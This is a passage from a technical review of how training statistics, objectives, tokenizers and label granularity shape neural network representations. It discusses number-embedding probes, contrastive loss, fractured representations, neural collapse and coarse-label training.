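$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr]$$

for some function $K$. Co-occurrence now depends only on the interval between the two words' seasons, which the earlier argument had to assume. Every seasonal word adds to the same yearly wave, so the wave's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of such words. The months account for only 144 entries, and erasing them barely disturbs it. An embedding with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary would have room to reproduce the erased entries, but one with 1,000 dimensions keeps only the strong patterns.

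In a further test, with the month–month entries still at 0, a matrix of just the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not help. So deleting the sentences that state a relationship may not remove it from a model's representations if enough other words reflect it.

### A pattern that a probe can't always read

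Numbers also produce periodic patterns, and Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, show that the same pattern can be readable in one model and unreadable in another. They studied the integers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token for Llama 3. With the embeddings $e(n)$ in numerical order, a Fourier transform measures how strongly they repeat every $T$ numbers:

$$S_T = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Bigl\lVert \sum_n \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n) \Bigr\rVert^2 + \Bigl\lVert \sum_n \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\; e(n) \Bigr\rVert^2\right)$$

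Here $N$ is 1,000, the sums run over all the numbers, and $S_T$ is the power at period $T$, with a large value counting as a spike. Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every model tested, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older word embeddings. The same spikes even appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

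Some researchers have taken such spikes as evidence that a model has learned remainders, such as whether a number is even or what its last digit is. Fu and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to predict the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Researchers trained several networks, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then tested whether a probe could predict a number's last digit ($T = 10$), on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy. The probe scored 85 on the transformer, so it got the last digit right for about 87 percent of numbers. It scored 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network. It scored no better than chance on an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, although the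 LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. It also scored at chance on the raw frequencies.

A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen. Sort the numbers into $T$ groups by remainder, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of group $r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics (the faster waves that also repeat every $T$ numbers). Then

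$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{r=0}^{T-1} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

The spikes measure how far apart the group averages are. If $\Phi_T$ is 0, all the groups have the same average, and a logistic regression, the kind of linear probe the researchers used, has nothing to fit. The paper says that every linear probe needs a spike to work, which is slightly too strong. If three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and three odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, but a cut at 0 still sorts four of the six correctly.

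A spike is not sufficient, because it carries no information about how widely each group spreads around its average. Imagine an embedding with a single dimension:

$$e(n) = A \times (\text{last digit of } n) + B \times (\text{the remaining digits of } n)$$

With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 on the line, and numbers ending in 4 start at 20, so nine cuts separate all ten groups. With the same $A$ and $B = 50$, the numbers lie in numerical order. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches with one answer each, and every long stretch contains all ten last digits about equally often, so its accuracy at identifying the last digit can't exceed 10.9 percent. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends on $A$ and not on $B$.

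The LSTM's embeddings had this problem in many dimensions. Its periodic signal lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit also varied widely. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the score from chance to 39 for $T = 10$ and 85 for $T = 2$.

### What the training text has to contain

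Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer fixed and changed its training data. In some runs, they limited how many numbers could influence one another or how many tokens of context the model received. In another, they kept the text but replaced its numbers with a sequence from other documents, so the sequence was still realistic but no longer fitted the words around it. In the most extreme version, they replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall.

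| Change to the training data | κ for T = 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the same frequencies | Chance |

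The spikes stayed nearly the same throughout, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. But the scores depended on the contexts. When no two numbers could interact, the model could learn only from the words around each number, and it reached 45.0. With numbers from other documents, it could learn only from their sequence, and it reached 28.8. Both scores are far below the original 85.4, so the two sources seem to complement each other.

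The optimizer also mattered, but its effect depended on the architecture. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a recent optimizer, and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent network, scored slightly higher with AdamW (80.1) than with Muon (76.7).

In eight published models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, probes for $T$ = 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98. Probes for remainders after division by 7 scored near chance in every model except the largest, DeepSeek-V3, where they scored 84.4.

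A high score shows only that the remainder can be decoded. Fu and colleagues looked for a link between decodability and behaviour by fine-tuning two of their transformers on addition. The one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. But using random numbers also removes everything else the text could teach about numbers, so decodable remainders may not explain the faster learning.

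### Addition and the tokenizer

Arithmetic practice can also make remainders readable, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 457,612 and 300,500, a model has to add 612 and 500, write 112 and carry 1 to the next group. Each group $c_i$ of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching groups in the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. The model therefore has to work with remainders after division by 1,000. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, those remainders also determine whether a number is even and what its last digit is. These models used the same table of embeddings for input and output, so the pressure to get the remainder right acted on the embeddings directly.

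Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits. Under both optimizers, the embeddings developed sharp spikes and nearly perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10. They also trained transformers on sums in which both numbers and the answer were below 1,000, so that each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. In these models, the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and the scores stayed near chance.

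Those two tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of possible examples. A closer comparison used six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model whose tokenizer split numbers into three-digit groups developed the spikes and the readable remainders, while the model whose tokenizer gave most numbers their own token developed neither. However, the second model had far more number tokens, so it must also have had much less training on each one.

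The number base also determines which remainders appear. Training on base-15 addition produced readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, while training on base 16 produced none. The researchers suggest that bases 10 and 15 help because each is a product of different primes, so a model can split the problem into smaller independent ones, whereas 16 is a power of a single prime. They tested only three bases, which is too few to establish this explanation.

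Together, the experiments show that the statistics of the text put a periodic pattern into the embeddings of almost any model. The data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer together determine whether the remainder can be computed from that pattern with a weighted sum.

### From word embeddings to large language models

The co-occurrence proofs apply to programs like word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, but not to a language model's activations, which change with context. Karkada and colleagues still found the predicted shapes in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with months on a circle and years on an open curve.

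The model also departed from the theory. In word embeddings, "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, Gemma's representation of it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. The tokenizer also affected the representations. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar representations. For the US states, the strongest axis distinguished names with two tokens, such as "New York", and the researchers left that axis out of the comparison.

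Co-occurrence may also explain how models represent categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that words tend to co-occur more often when they are closer in the hierarchy of WordNet, a database of relations such as "an owl is a bird". Their theory predicts from this that the strongest axes separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish. The prediction held in word2vec and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. A model of co-occurrence alone also reproduces a related pattern, in which the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly at right angles to "animal" itself. Other researchers had explained this pattern by what it would let a language model do. Language models may still use the structure, but it is not evidence that they have a special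 mechanism for hierarchies.

The link between patterns in text and structure in a model is harder to check when nobody knows which training text was responsible. Storan and colleagues analysed how Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, represents 188 stars and constellations, which earlier work had found arranged on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the representations should also show finer waves over the sphere, and they did in five of seven models. The researchers then looked for the sphere in text. They found no sign of it in the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample. They did find it in four star guides, but they had chosen these from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrence tracked positions in the sky. The average cosine similarity with the true positions was 0.55 for the guides, compared with 0.92 for the language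 model and 0.22 for shuffled objects. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap, an amount that is plausible for a model of that size but not confirmed. Most families of words also lack such a regular structure.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested the 1,000 most frequent tokens instead of hand-picked families. They averaged each token's representation over many contexts and tried to predict how this average changes from layer to layer by replacing attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, with fixed weights. Weights based on co-occurrence gave an average cosine similarity of 0.83 in GPT-2 and 0.72 in Gemma 2, only slightly better than the 0.80 and 0.69 from running each token through the model without any context.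 Weights based on the model's own average attention did better, at 0.91 and 0.83. In the newer Qwen 3 14B, co-occurrence scored only 0.26, but the calculation was numerically unstable, so this figure is hard to interpret. Co-occurrence may not be the only source of such structure. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when models that predict the next token develop semantic geometry without it.

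Simple statistics seem to matter most early in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) approximates a transformer's weights by statistics such as which tokens follow which and which share contexts. Adler and colleagues tested three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at different points in training. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they replaced the output of attention with an average that ignores word order. Over roughly the first 100 training steps, this made almost no difference to the prediction error, even though the error was falling quickly. The models were evidently learning from which words were present, not from their order. The replacement then began to increase the error at about the same point in all three models, around the time they began to use patterns from earlier in the same text. By the end of training,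 the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with the averages in place all three did about equally well.

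## How does the training objective decide which information is kept?

The training objective determines which information is useful for a model to represent. Representing the time of year helps a model that predicts words, because "ski" becomes easier to predict in a text about December, but it barely helps a spam filter trained on the same text.

For objectives that score probabilities, a short formula shows how. Let $T$ be the target, meaning whatever the network has to predict, and let $h$ be the representation. With the best possible head, the average cross-entropy loss is

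$$L_{\min} = H(T \mid h) = H(T) - I(h;T)$$

An encoder can lower the minimum average loss only by carrying more information about the target $T$, because it can't change the target's entropy $H(T)$. Suppose a greenhouse photographs tomatoes and peppers in equal numbers and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the representation carries no information about the type of fruit, the minimum average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the representation identifies the type, the minimum is 0, and adding information about whether the fruit is ripe can't lower it further.

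The formula neither rewards nor penalises keeping information about ripeness, so this information may survive by default. Other parts of the training may remove it, such as a narrow layer or weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step. Reinforcement learning raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, but the reward, like the loss, affects the representation only through the model's outputs.

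### Four common objectives

| Objective | Target | What lowers the loss | What gives no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The label | Differences between the classes | Differences within a class |
| Next-token prediction | The next piece of text | Anything that changes which words are likely to follow | Differences that never affect the wording |
| Masked reconstruction | Hidden parts of the input | Clues in the visible parts to the hidden ones | Visible details unrelated to the hidden parts |
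| Contrastive learning | The partner of a given item | Properties that partners share and other items lack | Properties that vary between partners |

Classification is the narrowest of these objectives. A label with two equally likely values carries one bit of information, so the choice of labels strongly affects which information is kept.

Next-token prediction rewards a wide range of information because every position in a text has a new target. Suppose "salt" follows "add the" once in 1,000 times in general text and once in 20 times in recipes. A model that represents the text as a recipe can reduce its loss on that word from 6.9 to 3.0. Frequency matters as much as the size of the reduction, because training lowers the average loss. A fact that reduces the loss by 5 on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.000005. A grammatical cue that reduces it by 0.01 on every tenth token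 lowers the average by 0.001, which is 200 times as much. The objective also doesn't distinguish truth from common error, so if most texts on a subject repeat the same mistake, predicting the mistake lowers the loss.

Masked reconstruction rewards a model for representing colour, because the colour of one half of a tomato helps predict the colour of the other half. For images, the loss is often the squared error averaged over the hidden pixels, which gives each of them the same weight. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a 10-by-10-pixel blemish covers 0.2 percent of the area, so predicting it correctly barely changes the average, even if the grower cares most about blemishes.

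### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning gives the network one item and several candidates, and the network has to identify the item's partner. In image training, the partner is usually another altered copy of the same photograph. The other candidates, called negatives, are copies of different photographs. CLIP uses the same method to pair images with captions. The similarity of two items is usually the cosine similarity of their representations. The most common loss is InfoNCE:

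$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity to the partner, $s_j$ is the similarity to the $j$-th of $K$ negatives, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the partner, so InfoNCE is a cross-entropy loss with the partner as the correct class.

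If the partner has similarity 0.8, three negatives each have similarity 0.2, and the temperature is 0.2, then the partner contributes $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and each negative contributes $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The probability of the partner is 54.6 / (54.6 + 3 × 2.72) ≈ 0.87, and the loss is −ln 0.87 ≈ 0.14.

If one of the negatives moves up to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.68 and the loss rises to 0.38. The gradient then pushes that negative away about seven times as hard as either of the others. Training therefore concentrates on the candidates that are easiest to confuse with the partner, and the encoder can lower the loss by representing whatever distinguishes them. Once it can identify the partner reliably, representing more detail lowers the loss very little. The target carries only two bits with four candidates but 12 bits with 4,096, which is one reason to train with many negatives.

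### What colour augmentation removes

Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder could match many of them by colour alone. To prevent this, designers often alter the colours of each crop at random. In the extreme case, every crop gets a new hue unrelated to the original, so the colour of one crop carries no information about the colour of its partner. An encoder that represented only colour could then do no better than guess among the four candidates, with a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

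Representing colour alongside shape now raises the loss too. With three negatives and a temperature of 0.2, an encoder that represents only shape and gives partners a similarity of 1 and negatives a similarity of 0 has a loss of 0.02. If colour contributes half of the similarity score, and random colours have an average similarity of 0, the partner's average similarity falls to 0.5 while the negatives' average stays at 0. The loss at these averages is 0.22, and random variation around them raises it further. Training will therefore tend to push colour out of the representation.

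Discarding colour becomes a problem when someone uses the encoder for a task that needs it. Suppose the greenhouse wants to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones of the same shape. If the encoder gives both the same representation, no head can do better than guessing. The greenhouse would have to train the encoder further or choose one with a different objective, such as masked reconstruction. In practice, augmentation usually changes colours only within limits, so representing some colour can still help an encoder meet its objective, and the problem should be less severe than in this example.

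He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, measured how augmentation changes the representations of ordinary, unaltered images. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using eight kinds of augmentation at four strengths each. One kind shifted the colours, and another turned between 3 and 10 percent of the training images grey. The researchers then recorded each network's activations for the same 10,000 test images, which gives a cloud of 10,000 points per network. To compare two clouds, they centred them, scaled them to the same size and rotated one to match the other as closely as possible. What remains is the distance

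$$\rho = \arccos\Bigl(\max_{O}\ \mathrm{Tr}\bigl[Z_2^\top Z_1 O\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the centred and scaled clouds, and $O$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. A distance of 0 means that the clouds have the same shape.

As the augmentation grew stronger, the representations moved away from those of a network trained without it, along fairly smooth paths. Different augmentations moved them in different directions, with average angles of about 60 to 81 degrees between the paths. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart, so the researchers suggest that the smaller angles indicate some similarity. But the angles could be smaller partly because every path starts from the same network. Three networks that differed only by chance would be about equally far from one another, forming a roughly equilateral triangle,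 so the paths from one to the other two would be about 60 degrees apart.

When the researchers augmented the training images by adding weak noise to a square patch, the representation changed about as much as it did with a new random starting point. The noise had a clearly larger effect only when its standard deviation reached about 0.2.

Turning 3 percent of the training images grey changed the networks' representations of some images much more than others. In an intermediate layer, the most affected images tended to share simple features such as bright background colours and diagonal edges. In the last layer before the output, the researchers saw no obvious pattern. They did not test the networks on a task that depends on colour, so it is unknown how much usable colour information the augmentation removed.

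### Comparing objectives

The cleanest way to compare objectives is to apply them to the same data. Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026), in *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures*, did this with questionnaires from a preschool trial in Cyprus. Each of the 757 pairs in their data combined a teacher's answers to 139 questions about their work and wellbeing with 82 ratings of one child's behaviour. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced the ratings to ten numbers per child. A clustering algorithm then sorted the children into four behavioural groups. Separately, the researchers used InfoNCE to train two encoders that place each teacher's answers near the matching child's ratings.

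With the contrastive encoders, the right child was among the ten closest to the teacher in 56.14 percent of cases, compared with 1.98 percent for PCA and 1.3 percent expected from guessing. But the contrastive representation preserved the behavioural groups less well. Adding a second objective, predicting the child's behaviour scores, restored some of the grouping but made the matching worse.

PCA had an advantage in the grouping test because it had produced the groups. The matching scores cover all 757 pairs, apparently including those used in training, so memorisation may explain part of the gain. The teachers also did the ratings themselves, so the encoders may have matched a teacher's habits in filling out forms. The effect of adding the second objective is more convincing, because the data and the encoders stayed the same.

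In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether image models that resemble each other on one set of images also do so on another. They compared 64 existing models, of which 30 had learned to classify labelled images, 20 were self-supervised and 14 had learned to match images with text. They measured the similarity of all 2,016 pairs of models on each of 23 datasets, which included flowers, aircraft, satellite images and tissue samples. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same images and runs from 0 to 1. For each pair of datasets, they then calculated the correlation between the two lists of similarities.

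The correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so the relationships between models largely carried over from one dataset to another. They carried over best among self-supervised models and worst between classifiers and image–text models. Architecture and size made less difference. On individual datasets, the image–text models were the most alike, but their similarities were less stable across datasets. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions, unlike self-supervised image training, tie a representation to particular categories, which may not fit a new dataset.

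The effects of objective and training data are hard to separate in a collection like this. For example, only image–text models were trained on the very largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. As a check, the researchers chose a convolutional network and a transformer for each objective and compared these six models with the others. The pattern was much the same for both architectures, but the models still differed in training data. In a smaller test, the researchers kept classification as the objective and changed the data. Four architectures trained on photographs of places had more consistent similarities than the same four trained on ImageNet, so the data also have an effect.

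The study also found many pairs of models that classified ImageNet well even though their representations were dissimilar.

### Same outputs, different representations

An objective that scores only outputs can't distinguish between networks that produce the same ones. Suppose a network has to draw a symmetric valley whose height at position $x$ is $2|x|$. One network computes $|x|$ and multiplies it by a single weight of 2. Another uses separate units for the two sides:

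$$y = 2\max(x,0) + 2\max(-x,0)$$

Both networks give the correct output everywhere, so they have the same loss. In the network that stores the slope in a single weight, changing that weight from 2 to 3 makes both sides of the valley steeper. The other network stores the slope twice, in separate weights, so changing one of them makes the valley lopsided.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that standard training tends to produce this kind of duplication. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several disconnected mechanisms handle one concept, and entangled because properties that should be independent change together. The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and different concepts kept separate.

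Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the image. Plotting a unit's activation at each pixel gives a picture of what that unit computes.

The original networks came from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and chose favourites. An evolutionary algorithm then made the next 15 by randomly altering the networks that produced those favourites, sometimes adding units or connections. Working without a fixed goal, users eventually arrived at images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

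The researchers converted the skull network into an equivalent one with standard layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. The two skulls look identical. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Varying one weight in the evolved network changed how wide the mouth opened, and varying another made the skull wink. Varying individual weights in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had no clear meaning.

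A network can store a feature as a combination of units, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was tidy in a way that single units don't show. They plotted the principal components of each layer and varied the weights in random directions, and still found disorder. They also found it in networks that used a standard activation function instead of Picbreeder's unusual mixture.

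Still, the evidence is three images, judged mainly by eye. People had selected those images from networks of this type, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, which may not be true of a photograph. Evolution also differed from gradient descent in several ways at once, including its use of human choice, its growing networks and its lack of a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target matters most. They cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as targets, produced much larger networks than the originals. They also note that symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors before anything like a face, so later images could build on it.

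It is uncertain whether large models have the same problem. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but failed three times out of three with chickens, ducks and geese. These results would fit a model that uses separate procedures for different objects, but unreliable arithmetic might also produce them. GPT-4 answered correctly for every kind of object. The researchers reply that its representations could still be fractured, like those of the network that produced the perfect skull, so outputs alone can't show whether a model has the problem.

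*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives a theoretical interpretation in which two representations can match on all the observed data but differ once someone intervenes. The two valley networks differ in this way when someone changes a weight.

### Can training find the tidier solution?

Several follow-up studies suggest that the disorder depends on details of the training. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a new version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, chose the images. Varying the weights of its skull network changed the image smoothly, and it usually still looked like a skull. But no weights neatly controlled the mouth or eyes, so the representation seems to lie between the two in the original comparison. This skull was also cruder than the human-bred one.

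Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce some of the symmetry seen in an evolved network if the network being trained has suitable connections. When they kept the evolved network's wiring and retrained the other weights, many units became symmetric. They also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. In one case, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns.

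Do and colleagues scored each network by changing one weight at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the image still showed the same object. For the skull, no weights passed after any of three standard pruning methods, while 5 to 18 percent passed after the new method, across three optimizer settings. For each image, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell with fewer or more. The score is an imperfect measure of tidiness because a weight that has no effect on the image passes as easily as one that opens the skull's mouth.

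Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective itself. Two of them had also worked on the original skull study. They trained a small second network to compress the main network's activations and rebuild them, and added the rebuilding error to the main network's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rebuild}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. If two solutions have equally good outputs, the one with more compressible activations now has the lower loss. In one version, the second network had to reduce each unit's pattern over 65,536 pixels to two numbers. The main network still drew the butterfly, and its units became visibly more regular.

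This fits the view in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that treats learning a representation as a form of compression. But a compact representation need not be factored. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compact network for a single skull might not include a separate control for the jaw.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether the added term helps a network generalise. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where a network may fit its training examples long before it can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In one run with weight decay alone, the transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99 percent accuracy on new problems. In the median run over eight random seeds, the fastest version of the new method needed about one-twelfth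 as many steps as weight decay alone. It reduces computation by less than that, because each step also involves running and training the second network. Modular division is also a very regular problem, so a preference for regular activations may help less with photographs or ordinary text.

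## How do the categories a system is taught change what it represents?

Two classifiers can share a loss function, an architecture and a set of photographs and still learn different representations, because their labels group the photographs differently. Suppose a linear head gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$. For an example whose correct class is $y$, gradient descent on the cross-entropy pushes the representation in the direction

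$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k p_k\,(w_y - w_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. Each example moves towards the weights of its own class and away from those of the classes the network confuses it with. In the lesion classifier with only the labels "benign" and "malignant", every push runs along one line, and melanoma and basal cell carcinoma move the same way. Labels that name the diagnosis make the two cancers rivals, so the pushes separate them.

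### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall as the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes approach 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured last-layer representations during this phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 models, using three families of convolutional network and seven image collections. The representations of each class's examples moved closer to their average, and the class averages spread out until they were equally far from the overall average and at equal angles to each other. They called this neural collapse. The head's weights also lined up with the class averages, so in effect the network chose the class with the nearest average.

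A short calculation gives the angle. Let $m_c$ be the direction from the overall average to the average of class $c$, scaled to length 1. If the $C$ classes are equally large and their averages equally far from the centre, these directions add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Bigl\lVert \sum_c m_c \Bigr\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

In a fully collapsed network, the angle between any two class averages is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten and just over 90 for 1,000. "Cat" is therefore as far from "dog" as from "truck", and the class averages no longer show which classes are alike.

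Neural collapse can make the distinctions within a class very small without erasing them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five labels. The representations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class. These later drew together into five, but each of the five still contained two smaller clusters after 1,000 passes through the data. A clustering algorithm with no access to the original labels split each of the five in two. A linear classifier trained on the resulting ten groups identified the original classes of new images with over 93 percent accuracy, about as well as the same architecture trained on all ten labels.

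This was probably an easy case. Airplanes and dogs have little in common, so the network had to recognise each to give both the same label. But two cancers may share enough features that a network can label both "malignant" without learning what distinguishes them.

Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that training objectives that encourage collapse improved transfer to new tasks, accuracy on rare classes and robustness to corrupted images, although ordinary cross-entropy kept slightly more variation within classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that collapsed representations make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, and describes a particularly severe loss of dimensions in networks trained on a single domain. Both can be true, since a representation that separates known classes cleanly may keep little of the information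 needed to detect that an input belongs to none of them.

### When finer labels improve accuracy

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analysed broad classes whose members do share a feature. In their model, nearly every cat has one feature shared by all cats, such as ear shape, and another specific to its breed. With $k$ equally common breeds, each breed's feature appears in only one in $k$ cat images, so the units that detect it grow about $k$ times more slowly than those that detect the shared feature. The response to the breed's feature is still weak when the shared feature has brought the loss close to zero, and little gradient remains to strengthen it. The network then fails on images without the shared feature, such as a close-up of fur. If the labels name the breeds, both features are equally frequent within each class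 and the network learns both.

The proof applies to a two-layer network and artificial data, but experiments partly agree with it. Hong and colleagues trained networks on wildlife photographs with labels of varying fineness, then fine-tuned them to distinguish 11 broad groups. Errors fell as the number of classes rose towards 1,000, but rose again when the labels became too fine. At the extreme, where every photograph has its own label, a network can assign the labels correctly by using trivial details.

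*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) found that in simpler networks, fine labels helped mainly when training examples were scarce relative to the number of parameters. The benefit also depended on how the fine classes were grouped. A network can separate animals from vehicles without telling cats from dogs, but it has to tell them apart to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. Fine labels consistently helped on the grouping that needed the most extra distinctions and never helped on the one that needed the fewest. The paper also cites a skin lesion classifier for which training on detailed diagnoses was crucial, even though its task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions.

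### Eight classes against a thousand

These studies judge a representation by its accuracy. Mehta and Bonner (2026) instead asked how closely representations match human and monkey vision in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They needed label sets that covered the same images but had different numbers of labels, so they built them from the representations of existing networks, mainly CLIP and the early image classifier AlexNet.

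They passed 1,261,406 ImageNet photographs through one of these source networks and found the principal components of its representations. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gave two classes. For CLIP, this split roughly separated natural objects from manufactured ones. Splitting again along the second component gave four classes, and six splits gave 64. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels, using 80 percent of the photographs. The main networks had AlexNet's general design, and only the size of the output layer changed with the number of classes. A matching network learned the 1,000 original ImageNet categories from the same photographs.

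Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with three sets of measurements, using representational similarity analysis, which tests whether two systems agree on which items are alike:

- brain scans (fMRI) of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes
- electrode recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at pictures of objects
- 4.7 million judgments by about 12,000 people, who chose the odd one out of three pictured objects.

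Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network's agreement with high-level visual cortex in both species. Their advantage on the human judgments was clearer. The eight-class network agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did for 82 percent of the 1,854 objects. It also agreed with people better overall than every published model in the comparison, including versions of CLIP and DINOv3, but the researchers did not test the differences from the published models for statistical significance. Networks trained on coarse labels for 10,000 photographs also beat the 1,000-class network trained on about a million. The general pattern held for three larger architectures, including a vision transformer. Training made little difference to agreement with early visual cortex, which responds to simpler properties such as edges.

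A label from $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 3 bits for eight classes and about 10 for 1,000. This limit applies to each label and doesn't count the knowledge used to choose the classes. CLIP had already learned from images and captions which differences matter, and its first three components pass on some of that knowledge.

Whether coarse labels help depends on how the classes are chosen. When Mehta and Bonner made the same kind of splits using the principal components of raw pixels, the resulting networks matched high-level cortex even less than an untrained network did.

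Coarse training seems to do more than discard the minor dimensions of an ordinary representation. If that were all it did, the two kinds of network should have agreed with people about equally well when reduced to a few leading principal components. The researchers made this reduction and found that the coarsely trained network agreed with people better from three components onwards. However, they used the layer that suited the coarse network best, which may have put the other at a disadvantage.

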